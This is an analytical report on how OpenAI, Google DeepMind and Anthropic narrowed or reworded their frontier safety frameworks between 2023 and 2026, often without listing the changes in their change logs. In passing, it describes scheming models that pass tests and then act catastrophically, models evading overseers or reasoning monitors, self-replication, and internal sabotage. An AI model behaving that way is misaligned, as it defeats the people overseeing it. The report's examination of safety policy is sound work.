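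OpenAI offered a set of rules and investigations in place of the persuasion domain. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, looks for influence operations among its users, and supports laws on labelling AI content. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, a policy institute, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach. He suggested that persuasion might now be a matter for society and regulators, or part of OpenAI's existing guidelines on developing and using models. He thought it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive power is still disputed.

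Krishna's description is fair, and it doesn't rule out the new approach working. The two approaches differ mainly in when protection starts. A threshold can hold back a model before anyone uses it, whereas an investigation starts once a campaign is under way and succeeds only if OpenAI catches it. Usage rules also deal mostly with customers who try to manipulate other people, and do much less about a model that manipulates its own users without being asked. OpenAI addressed manipulation again in 2026, in a separate document it wrote for legal compliance.

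Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worried about a broader pattern of companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their models get close to it. Persuasion only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI had rated the risk medium for at least eight months and GPT-4.5 had just set new records, but no model had reached a high rating.

### Risk levels, rivals and fine-tuned models

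OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, explaining in the change log that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This explanation is a little odd because the old framework's central rule allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. But "medium" in that rule meant little more than "not high", and a framework can set the same limit without a medium level.

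Readers did lose information. The old scores showed that o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach medium on autonomy, an early sign of the direction capabilities were taking. Under the new framework, the same model would simply be below high, like all its predecessors. Mowshowitz regretted losing the lower levels because he had used them to estimate how far each model had moved up the scale.

Another new clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a domain if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability in that domain and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

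Critics saw the start of a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, who are usually hard on OpenAI, were more favourable. Stein-Perlman thought a public promise to stay safer than the rival was better than no promise, though he did not trust OpenAI to keep it. Mowshowitz liked the public acknowledgement most, and wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what that company had done wrong.

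The condition that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's is weaker than it looks, because almost any safeguards would meet it if the rival had none. The limit therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

The change Adler caught was in how OpenAI tests its models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot is mediocre at planning laboratory work. Someone who steals its weights could train it on thousands of laboratory protocols and make it considerably better. Testing the ordinary chatbot would not reveal this. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, so that it would see the worst case.

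In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises to test a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and to give it the best available tools. The framework mentions fine-tuning as a testing method only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model also counts as a change that can require new tests. This greatly narrows the earlier promise on fine-tuning but does not eliminate it. If a model stays on OpenAI's servers, the framework no longer requires the company to test what someone who stole it could fine-tune it to do.

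Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but said he was happy overall that the company had updated a document it was not strictly required to update. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest* quoted him accepting that people could disagree about whether tests on fine-tuned models are necessary. He also thought it better for OpenAI to drop a promise than to keep it on paper and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

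There is some evidence that OpenAI had not been following the old promise. Stein-Perlman wrote that the company had ignored the part about fine-tuning. That may be a little too strong, because OpenAI reported using "custom training where relevant" for GPT-4o and trained a research version to answer dangerous biology questions directly. But the old promise seems to have meant training a model to be better at making weapons, not just training it to stop refusing.

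### What the change log left out

The framework's change log has twelve entries, and the one on testing methods should have mentioned the fine-tuning change but didn't. Instead, OpenAI wrote that it was providing "more detail" on its approach and would consider a range of techniques. Anyone who read only the log would have concluded that the tests had become more thorough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post announcing the new version, does not mention fine-tuning either.

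Checking both versions against the post and the log gives this result:

| Change | Label | Where OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of persuasion | Announced | Blog post and change log |
| Removal of the low and medium levels | Announced | Blog post and change log |
| New clause on rivals | Announced | Blog post and change log |
| Move of nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list | Logged | Change log |
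| Break-up of model autonomy | Logged | A box on changes in the main text |
| Lower priority for emergency safety drills | Logged | Change log |
| Narrower promise to test fine-tuned models | Unlisted | Nowhere |
| Removal of the "unknown unknowns" search | Unlisted | Nowhere |
| Outside audits at OpenAI's discretion | Unlisted | Nowhere |
| Removal of tests at each doubling of effective compute | Unlisted | Nowhere |
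| Higher critical threshold for AI research | Unlisted | Nowhere |

Two of the logged changes are borderline. The blog post lists nuclear weapons and both kinds of autonomy among the new research categories but does not indicate that OpenAI had previously tracked them.

In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results. Under the April 2025 version, it brings in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. Stein-Perlman called the new wording weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

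The entry on effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, concerns the timing of tests. OpenAI used to promise new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, including during training. An outsider with good estimates of OpenAI's computing power could have used that threshold to ask whether a test was overdue. The new version lets the company choose a suitable point during development.

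OpenAI introduced its log as a list of key changes and never claimed that it was complete. But all five unlisted changes loosen the framework in some way, while the log includes entries on clarifying the governance process and on how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate to one another. OpenAI may have left out the removal of the fine-tuning promise because it thought the promise no longer had any practical effect. Mowshowitz told his readers not to rely on the log.

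The company did not explain the omission in press coverage either. When CyberScoop asked about its testing policies later that month, a spokesperson pointed to passages in the framework about severe harms and about which releases it covers. These passages have little to do with why the company dropped its fine-tuning promise or left the change out of the log.

### Stein-Perlman's mixed verdict

Despite the deletions, Stein-Perlman thought the new framework had a more sensible structure than the old one and explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together.

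His main example was misuse. Under the old framework, OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards to a model and then rerun the same dangerous-capability tests. If the model refused to answer, its risk score went down. This shows only that the safeguards work against someone who doesn't try to get around them. A determined user will try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's refusals. Under the new version, OpenAI has to examine whether the safeguards withstand such attacks, and it called its earlier method flawed in the change log.

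He also welcomed the attention to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The old framework had a single sentence on this, which he found extremely frustrating. The new one covers harm caused by models that OpenAI is using internally before public release, and it explicitly applies to powerful agents that the company never sells.

Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model with high capability, but it doesn't specify how sure it must be that it has done so. Only high capability in cybersecurity clearly triggers the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI could also count a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence that it is safe. Stein-Perlman considered this a serious mistake, because a scheming model could behave well in tests and then do something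 catastrophic on rare occasions.

Mowshowitz was more negative and called the new version a step backwards on balance. Part of his reason was that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the internal safety group and only the board can overrule the leadership, but this was also true of the old version.

The two disagreed outright about persuasion. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to remove it. He was somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but much less about their power to change people's views, which OpenAI had concentrated on. The old heading combined these two concerns, but someone can think the political tests were a distraction and still want a threshold for manipulation.

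### Did Fortune's headline match the text?

The day after the update, Fortune ran Goldman and Kahn's article and reported in its headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". This is close to true in the ordinary sense of "critical", because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list of the most serious dangers, saying that it did not meet the criteria for inclusion.

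"Critical" is also the name of the framework's highest level, so a reader who knew that could think the headline meant OpenAI had once rated its models a critical risk for manipulation and had now changed the rating. But no model had scored above medium. "No longer tracks" would have been just as short and avoided the confusion.

A larger problem with the article is that Goldman and Kahn opened by reporting that OpenAI had said it would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion outside the framework and continue to study its models' persuasive capabilities. It dropped the obligation to test for persuasion before release and may well have stopped testing, but the framework does not establish that.

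They also wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium. The old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with high-risk abilities in 2023 if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. Mowshowitz disliked the new rule and called it a retreat, but he concluded that it was not a functional change, since both versions rely on safeguards to make a dangerous model safe enough to release.

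The article reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. This is a possible reading, since the framework's clause on competitors covers critical capability. But the article left out the clause's conditions on overall risk and stronger safeguards. The framework also separately requires OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

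Goldman and Kahn reported Adler's finding within a day, along with his praise for the update. It concerned the only change in their article that OpenAI had not listed, and it appeared below the headline and the paragraphs on persuasion and risk levels, all of which covered changes OpenAI had announced.

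## Google DeepMind drops autonomy, then adds deception and manipulation (2024 to 2026)

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has since revised it three times. In February 2025 it removed autonomy as a risk domain and added a section on models that deceive the people overseeing them. That September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added manipulation. Journalists mostly covered the additions. In February 2026 The Midas Project questioned whether Google had kept a promise in the framework to reassess upgraded models, and nine weeks later Google narrowed that promise.

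### The risk domains in four versions

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (models that speed up the development of AI). Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in late July.

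| Risk domain | May 2024 (1.0) | February 2025 (2.0) | September 2025 (3.0) | April 2026 (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One threshold | None | None | None |
| Biological weapons, later all CBRN | Two | One | One | One, plus a tracked level |
| Cyberattack | Two | Two | One | One |
| Automated AI research | Two | Two | Two | Two |
| Deception and loss of control | None | Two, exploratory | Two, "illustrative only" | One tracked level |
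| Manipulation | None | None | One, exploratory | One, exploratory |

Google had signalled some of these changes in 2024, when it named misaligned AI, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as candidates for later versions. It added both nine months later.

Google removed some thresholds from domains it kept. In 2024 it had one biology threshold for helping amateurs make known agents and another for helping experts, with a PhD or more, develop new ones. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced both with a single threshold for helping a "low-resourced actor" cause mass casualties, and did not explain what had happened to the expert threshold. Version 3.0 widened this to "low to medium resourced actors", which may cover some experts again. Google also deleted a threshold for automating cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations.

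Version 2.0 also dropped Google's aim of testing its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It replaced that schedule with the sentence Stein-Perlman complained about, in which Google "intend[s]" to evaluate its best models regularly. OpenAI dropped a similar schedule two months later.

### Did Google drop autonomy or absorb it?

The 2024 autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google treated this as a misuse risk, so it was mainly worried that a person would set such a model loose.

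Google disclosed the removal in a footnote to version 2.0's table of thresholds, which makes it a logged change. It said that the section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. It also said that its threat models for misuse suggested an autonomous model would need no heightened deployment safeguards, and that security at level 2 of a scale devised by the research institute RAND would be adequate.

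The first reason is only partly convincing, because the new section measures something else. A model reaches the section's first threshold when it understands its own situation, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. A model that copies itself across rented servers because a criminal told it to would have crossed the old threshold, but it might be unable to deceive its operators and so never cross the new one.

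The second reason is also incomplete, because Google recommended level 2 security for CBRN weapons and cyberattack too, yet kept thresholds for both. The argument therefore depends on the claim that autonomy needs no extra deployment safeguards, and Google did not publish the threat models behind that claim. In another footnote, Google wrote that its standard process for deployment safeguards was "worth applying to all" of its thresholds.

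Google dropped the autonomy domain but kept the part about models acting against their operators. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later when it moved self-replication to its research list. After that, neither company had a threshold for a model that spreads on its own.

### How the AI research threshold changed

Google kept its threshold for models that accelerate AI research, but reworded it twice. In 2024, a model reached the threshold if it "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, the threshold became a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress running substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast. Since September 2025, a model reaches the threshold only if it "has been used to accelerate AI development"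 and progress has sped up substantially "from historical rates", with no number specified.

The change from three to two may not make the threshold stricter, because the first figure measures the pace of algorithmic progress and the second measures the pace of AI progress overall, which also depends on computing power. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half, tripling the pace of algorithmic work while computing power grows as before would double the overall pace, so the two figures could describe roughly the same speed-up.

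The change of verb matters more. Under the 2024 wording, Google had to estimate what a model could do if many researchers used it, so a model could cross the threshold before anyone had used it. The current wording requires the acceleration to have happened already. Google does set alert thresholds meant to warn it earlier, and it may use internal data on its own progress, which is probably better evidence than any benchmark. But outsiders don't have that data, and without a figure, they have no standard to hold Google to if it concedes some acceleration but calls it less than substantial.

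In the post announcing version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions. They did not mention the deleted figure or the deleted cyberattack threshold. Version 3.0 did not list these deletions either, because its section on past changes gave only the dates of the two earlier versions.

### Safeguards that depend on other developers

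In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Suppose Google and a competitor each have a model that can automate AI research. Google secures its weights at great expense, which also slows its own researchers, and the competitor does not. A thief will steal the competitor's model, and the world is hardly safer than if Google had spent nothing. Google therefore presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

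This is a reasonable argument about theft and misuse, since an attacker can choose the least protected model. It is much weaker for a model that Google runs on its own systems and might lose control of, because monitoring that model helps regardless of what Larkfield does. Yet the clause covered all the protocols in the framework, apparently including the tests. Unlike the clause on rivals that OpenAI adopted that April, it had no conditions.

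Google removed the sentence in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and wrote instead that safeguards are most effective when the whole industry adopts them. But Google now considers other companies' behaviour when deciding whether to release a model. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Similarly, its security for model weights can be adequate if it matches the protection that others give to similar models. Version 2.0 allowed a looser comparison, and only for security. A reader who compared only the overviews of the two versions would wrongly conclude that Google had withdrawn the condition, because the new, more specific one is in the release criteria.

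Google also softened its language about pausing deployment or development. In 2024 it wrote that it "would put on hold" either one, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 has no such passage, but before Google releases a model that has crossed a threshold, it must still approve a safety case, which is a written argument that it has reduced the risk enough.

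### Manipulation comes in, and misalignment becomes "illustrative"

The new manipulation threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably add to expected harm on a severe scale. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the threshold built on Google's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google labelled it exploratory and recommended fairly light security, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Google used this reasoning only to decide how much protection the domain needs, though it could also be used to argue for leaving manipulation out of the framework.

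One visible result of the addition is that Google publishes test results for manipulation. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google's version of a system card, Google DeepMind reported that the odds of a change in belief were up to 3.6 times as high with the model as in a comparison without AI. Its predecessor had the same score. Google wrote that this was below its alert threshold but did not give the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

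The announcement was less accurate about misalignment. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had expanded the framework to deal with models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. This is true of the thresholds for AI research, where Google now also requires a safety case before it uses a model on a large scale internally. But the misalignment section itself became weaker. Google called it "illustrative only", attached no release criteria to its thresholds, and cut a passage recommending "control evaluations", which test whether the safeguards would hold if the model tried to get around them.

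### Why the additions made the news

Coverage of the first version was brief and fairly friendly. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* listed the four domains and described the progress as encouraging, but said there was a long way to go. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, objected that Google had not published a plan for what it would do when a model reached the warning level.

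Google's announcement of version 2.0, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), led with stronger security, while Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) opened with the measures against deceptive models. The Decoder described the two deception thresholds and Google's warning that unrestricted access to a model able to automate AI research could be "catastrophic". In September 2025, iTnews put the new manipulation domain in its headline, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) led with manipulation and resistance to shutdown.

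Fortune's headline about OpenAI that April had been about a removal. The most likely explanation for the difference is that journalists writing on the day of release start from the company's announcement. OpenAI included the removal of persuasion in its post, whereas Google put the removal of autonomy in the ninth footnote of a PDF. Persuasion is also easier for general readers to understand than a model renting servers, so disclosure may not fully explain the difference. Still, OpenAI was more open about its removal and got the worse headline, which gives developers a reason to disclose removals in footnotes.

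### The Deep Think dispute

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend much more computation on each answer. Google had previously treated it as needing its own safety work. The August 2025 release came with a separate model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it held back the Deep Think version for more safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

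On 12 February 2026 the company announced a "major upgrade" to Gemini 3 Deep Think. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could use it that day. The announcement contained no safety results.

Under version 3.0, then in force, Google was to carry out a further risk assessment if a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A score that more than doubled would very likely meet that test. But Google didn't have to repeat steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", and it had no duty to publish the results.

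Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. He argued that incentives are bad if companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that disclose nothing escape it. Gallagher reported Google's two answers to The Midas Project's questions: Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations still applied, and Google had done further tests. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google then corrected its initial statement and said the upgrade did not technically trigger the framework's requirements. It promised to share the additional tests shortly.

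Google's pages support Gallagher's suspicion that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the company described that model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. The benchmark table on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page lists the February system with the 84.6% score as "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think".

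The first answer was true in the sense that Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. But the defence holds only if the two models were similar enough for the old tests to apply, and they were not. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same benchmark without Deep Think. Of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the new Deep Think mode, about 46 came from the new model and only 7.5 from the extra computation.

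Noam Brown of OpenAI partially defended Google while people still believed that Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more computation. He argued that the release changed little, because anyone who paid for enough computation could get similar results from Gemini 3 Pro. He proposed that companies instead measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation on one question. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could build an equally good system, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in such a system from the start, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. Brown's proposal is good, and most frameworks date from before this way of buying performance became common. But it doesn't justify Google's answer, because Deep Think was not just the old model with more computation.

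The results Google eventually published were mostly reassuring. In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company said it had followed the framework's protocols in a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model reached no critical threshold, though it passed the alert threshold for cyberattack, as its predecessor had. Deep Think did considerably worse on cyberattack than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of computation. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently.

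Google therefore seems to have run the tests, though the card doesn't establish whether it finished them before subscribers got access. Mowshowitz was glad of the tests but said the delay was unacceptable, as was the claim that the framework did not require them. He also thought a model this important needed more than a brief summary. British lawmakers had made a similar complaint in August 2025, when they criticised the late and "minimal" model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported. Google replied then that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its Seoul commitments.

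### Google rewrites the rule

On 17 April 2026 Google published version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which requires a full assessment of an upgraded model only if its performance has increased materially and, in Google's judgment, the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable. In version 3.0, a material increase was enough to require reassessment, and Google cited the possible effect on that justification as the reason.

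The rule has some merit, because a model can get much better at abstract puzzles without getting better at helping someone make a weapon, and Google may run shorter versions of its tests to confirm that a model is still below the thresholds. But the new text would also make it much easier for Google to defend its February position that a large jump in capability did not trigger the framework. The timing alone does not show that the dispute led to the change.

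Version 3.1 was the first with a real change log, but the entry that covers this change reads "Included more detail on our risk management process" and doesn't list the second condition. OpenAI had also used the phrase "more detail" in the log entry that should have mentioned its narrower promise on fine-tuned models. Google announced the new version by adding two sentences to the September 2025 blog post, and they too mentioned only "more detail".

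*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the most careful outside review, by a member of the research institute GovAI, also missed it. The reviewer noted the new procedure for checking upgraded models and thought the text made it clearer when Google reassesses them. The review was favourable overall and welcomed the tracked levels, which bring in safeguards before a risk becomes severe, and a higher security standard to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It criticised Google for not identifying in the governance section who can block a release, and for not explaining the line between "significant" and "severe" harm from CBRN weapons.

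Version 3.1 turns one misalignment threshold from an illustration into a firm rule and drops the other. Google must now reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own internal use, once a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out its undermining human control. The dropped threshold covered models whose scheming would escape even a monitor reading their reasoning. In the change log, Google writes that it "incorporated" misalignment into the domain for AI research, but it does not mention the dropped threshold.

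## Anthropic rewrites its thresholds before releasing Claude Opus 4 (October 2024 to May 2025)

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter safeguards it calls level 3. Eight days earlier it had narrowed the level 3 requirements, so that its security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". In March it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for level 4 before it reached level 3. Anthropic recorded both changes in its change log, and a journalist and a researcher publicised them within a day of the release.

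### How the safety levels work

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs capability thresholds with numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse by users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Level 2 is the baseline, and its security should stop most opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and attempted theft by attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies. Level 4 would protect the weights against states, but as of May 2025 Anthropic had only outlined it.

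A model can move up a level without anyone proving that it is dangerous. Anthropic fully tests a model once it is notably more capable than the last one tested, which means a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements such as fine-tuning. If the company can't show that the model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it. It then applies the level-3 safeguards and checks that the model doesn't need level 4. If the level-3 safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must use temporary measures that give the same assurance. If it can't, it must withdraw the model or, if the problem is security, delete the weights.

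Anthropic revised the policy three times before it released Opus 4:

| | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.0 (October 2024) | 2.1 (March 2025) | 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Threshold for level 3 | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Checkpoint |
| AI research | None | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| CBRN weapons | Tests planned | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
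| Cyberattack | Tests planned | No threshold, "ongoing assessment" | Same | Same |
| Employees whom level-3 security need not stop | Not specified | Highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Same | Anyone with access to systems that process weights, or working for a state |

### Autonomy and cyberattack in version 2.0

Under version 1.0, a model reached level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic defined this as success on half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. The tasks were steps toward surviving on the internet, such as acquiring money, navigating computer systems and avoiding shutdown. Anthropic listed five of them as placeholders.

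Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", defined as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same length. A model that reaches the checkpoint gets more tests. Anthropic aims to have level-3 security fully or nearly in place by then, but the policy does not require it to apply the full level-3 standard. Anthropic explained in the change log that it had chosen the original threshold as a placeholder while it studied the threats. It now believed that abilities at that level did not need the level-3 standard.

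Anthropic made this change before Google and OpenAI did, and explained its reasons more clearly than either. It also added an AI research threshold for models that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress.

Cyberattacks are a less clear case, because version 1.0 had no firm boundary to remove. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance with company policy by the Washington think tank IAPS, found that Anthropic had committed to developing tests for cyber threats, as it had for CBRN weapons and self-replication, but had not detailed where the boundaries between levels would lie. Version 2.0 set a threshold for CBRN weapons but not for cyberattacks, which Anthropic put on a separate list of abilities that need investigation, partly because the same skills might help defenders. It promised to test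 for these abilities "either pre- or post-deployment", so it could release a model before testing it. The change log has no entry on this. OpenAI and Google both had cyberattack thresholds at the time.

Neither list included persuasion. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but wrote that nobody yet understood it well enough to make a commitment. OpenAI took a similar position six months later, when it removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked.

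### Stein-Perlman changes his mind

In its announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the new version as "significantly updated" after a year of experience. Much of that experience had led Anthropic towards general rules. Version 1.0 had set out specific security measures for level 3, such as a strict inventory of software and physical sweeps of the offices. Version 2.0 instead named the attackers that level 3 had to resist and gave broad criteria for judging whether it did. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score, objecting that the policy had become vaguer.

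Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch at first agreed about security. He wrote that the new standard was very far from passing the "LeCun test", which asks whether a policy would still keep people safe if the person applying it thought the dangers were nonsense. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who doubts those dangers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that the new version was more specific about the most important thing, whom Anthropic had to defend against. Stein-Perlman changed his mind, reasoning that promising particular measures would waste effort because nobody yet knew which ones would matter most.

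He still wanted outsiders to audit the result, because without an audit, a company that promises an outcome instead of a specific measure is the only judge of whether it has succeeded. An Anthropic employee answered that no outside group could currently do such an audit. Someone from METR disagreed, writing that companies' willingness to share access and information limited such audits more than METR's capacity did.

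Stein-Perlman also withdrew a more serious charge, that Anthropic had misdescribed its old autonomy threshold when it reported tests of an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus. Other readers checked version 1.0 and found its wording confusing but Anthropic's reading defensible, because the five listed tasks were only examples. He apologised and corrected the claim wherever he had made it.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a list of four instances where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one domain were not designed to leave the safety margin the policy required. Few companies volunteer such information. Anthropic judged the risk minimal each time, which is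 plausible for the three-day delay. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the rule. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, loosened the wording on autonomy tasks, and removed the fixed margin. Greenblatt later suspected that Anthropic had also responded to a shortfall in security by changing the rule.

### AI research becomes two thresholds

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic published version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which split the AI research threshold in two. A model reaches "AI R&D-4" when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It reaches "AI R&D-5" when it can dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of ordinary progress into one.

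Anthropic estimated ordinary progress from 2018 to 2024 by multiplying three annual growth factors. The computing power developers used to train leading models grew about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Together these give about 35 times a year. Two years at that rate gives about 1,200 times (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year.

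The split also changed the safeguards. In version 2.0, level-3 security was the minimum for either ability, but Anthropic expected to need protection against states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". After the split, AI R&D-5 requires level-4 security, but AI R&D-4 requires only level 3, and Anthropic no longer says it expects to need more. Anthropic did firm up another requirement for AI R&D-4, which now calls for a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The change log says Anthropic "provided additional detail" on the safeguards but doesn't mention the lower security expectation.

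The numbering confuses even people who follow the policy closely, because "AI R&D-4" leads to level 3 and "AI R&D-5" to level 4. Version 2.1 also added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, which does lead to level 4. A model reaches it if it could make a team of newly qualified PhD biologists roughly as capable as a world-class state weapons programme.

### The insider footnote of 14 May

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that level-3 security has to resist, and the change is in a footnote to those two words.

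In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. In the new footnote, Anthropic promises to deal with "basic insider risk" and excludes any insider who is sophisticated or works for a state. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or "can request time-limited access" to them.

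The word "sophisticated" therefore no longer refers to skill. If Larkfield adopted the same definition, an engineer who can ask for an hour on a server that runs the chatbot would be a sophisticated insider, even if she had no idea how to smuggle out a large file, and Larkfield would not have to protect the weights from her. It would have to protect them from a gifted hacker in the sales department, who would be a basic insider.

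Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. It said the danger at the lower weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a reliable jailbreak than through theft. The "relatively small number" of employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore makes little difference. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic worries mainly about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

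The argument about weapons is partly reasonable, since a terrorist looking for help with a pathogen will probably try a jailbreak before recruiting an Anthropic engineer. But one theft can produce many users if the thief sells or publishes the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that stolen weights would give attackers persistent, unmonitored access, which is the kind of access the company's weapons scenarios depend on.

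### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt, who had praised version 2.0 for naming the attackers, objected when Anthropic shortened the list. On 23 May, the day after the release, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies were supposed to work.

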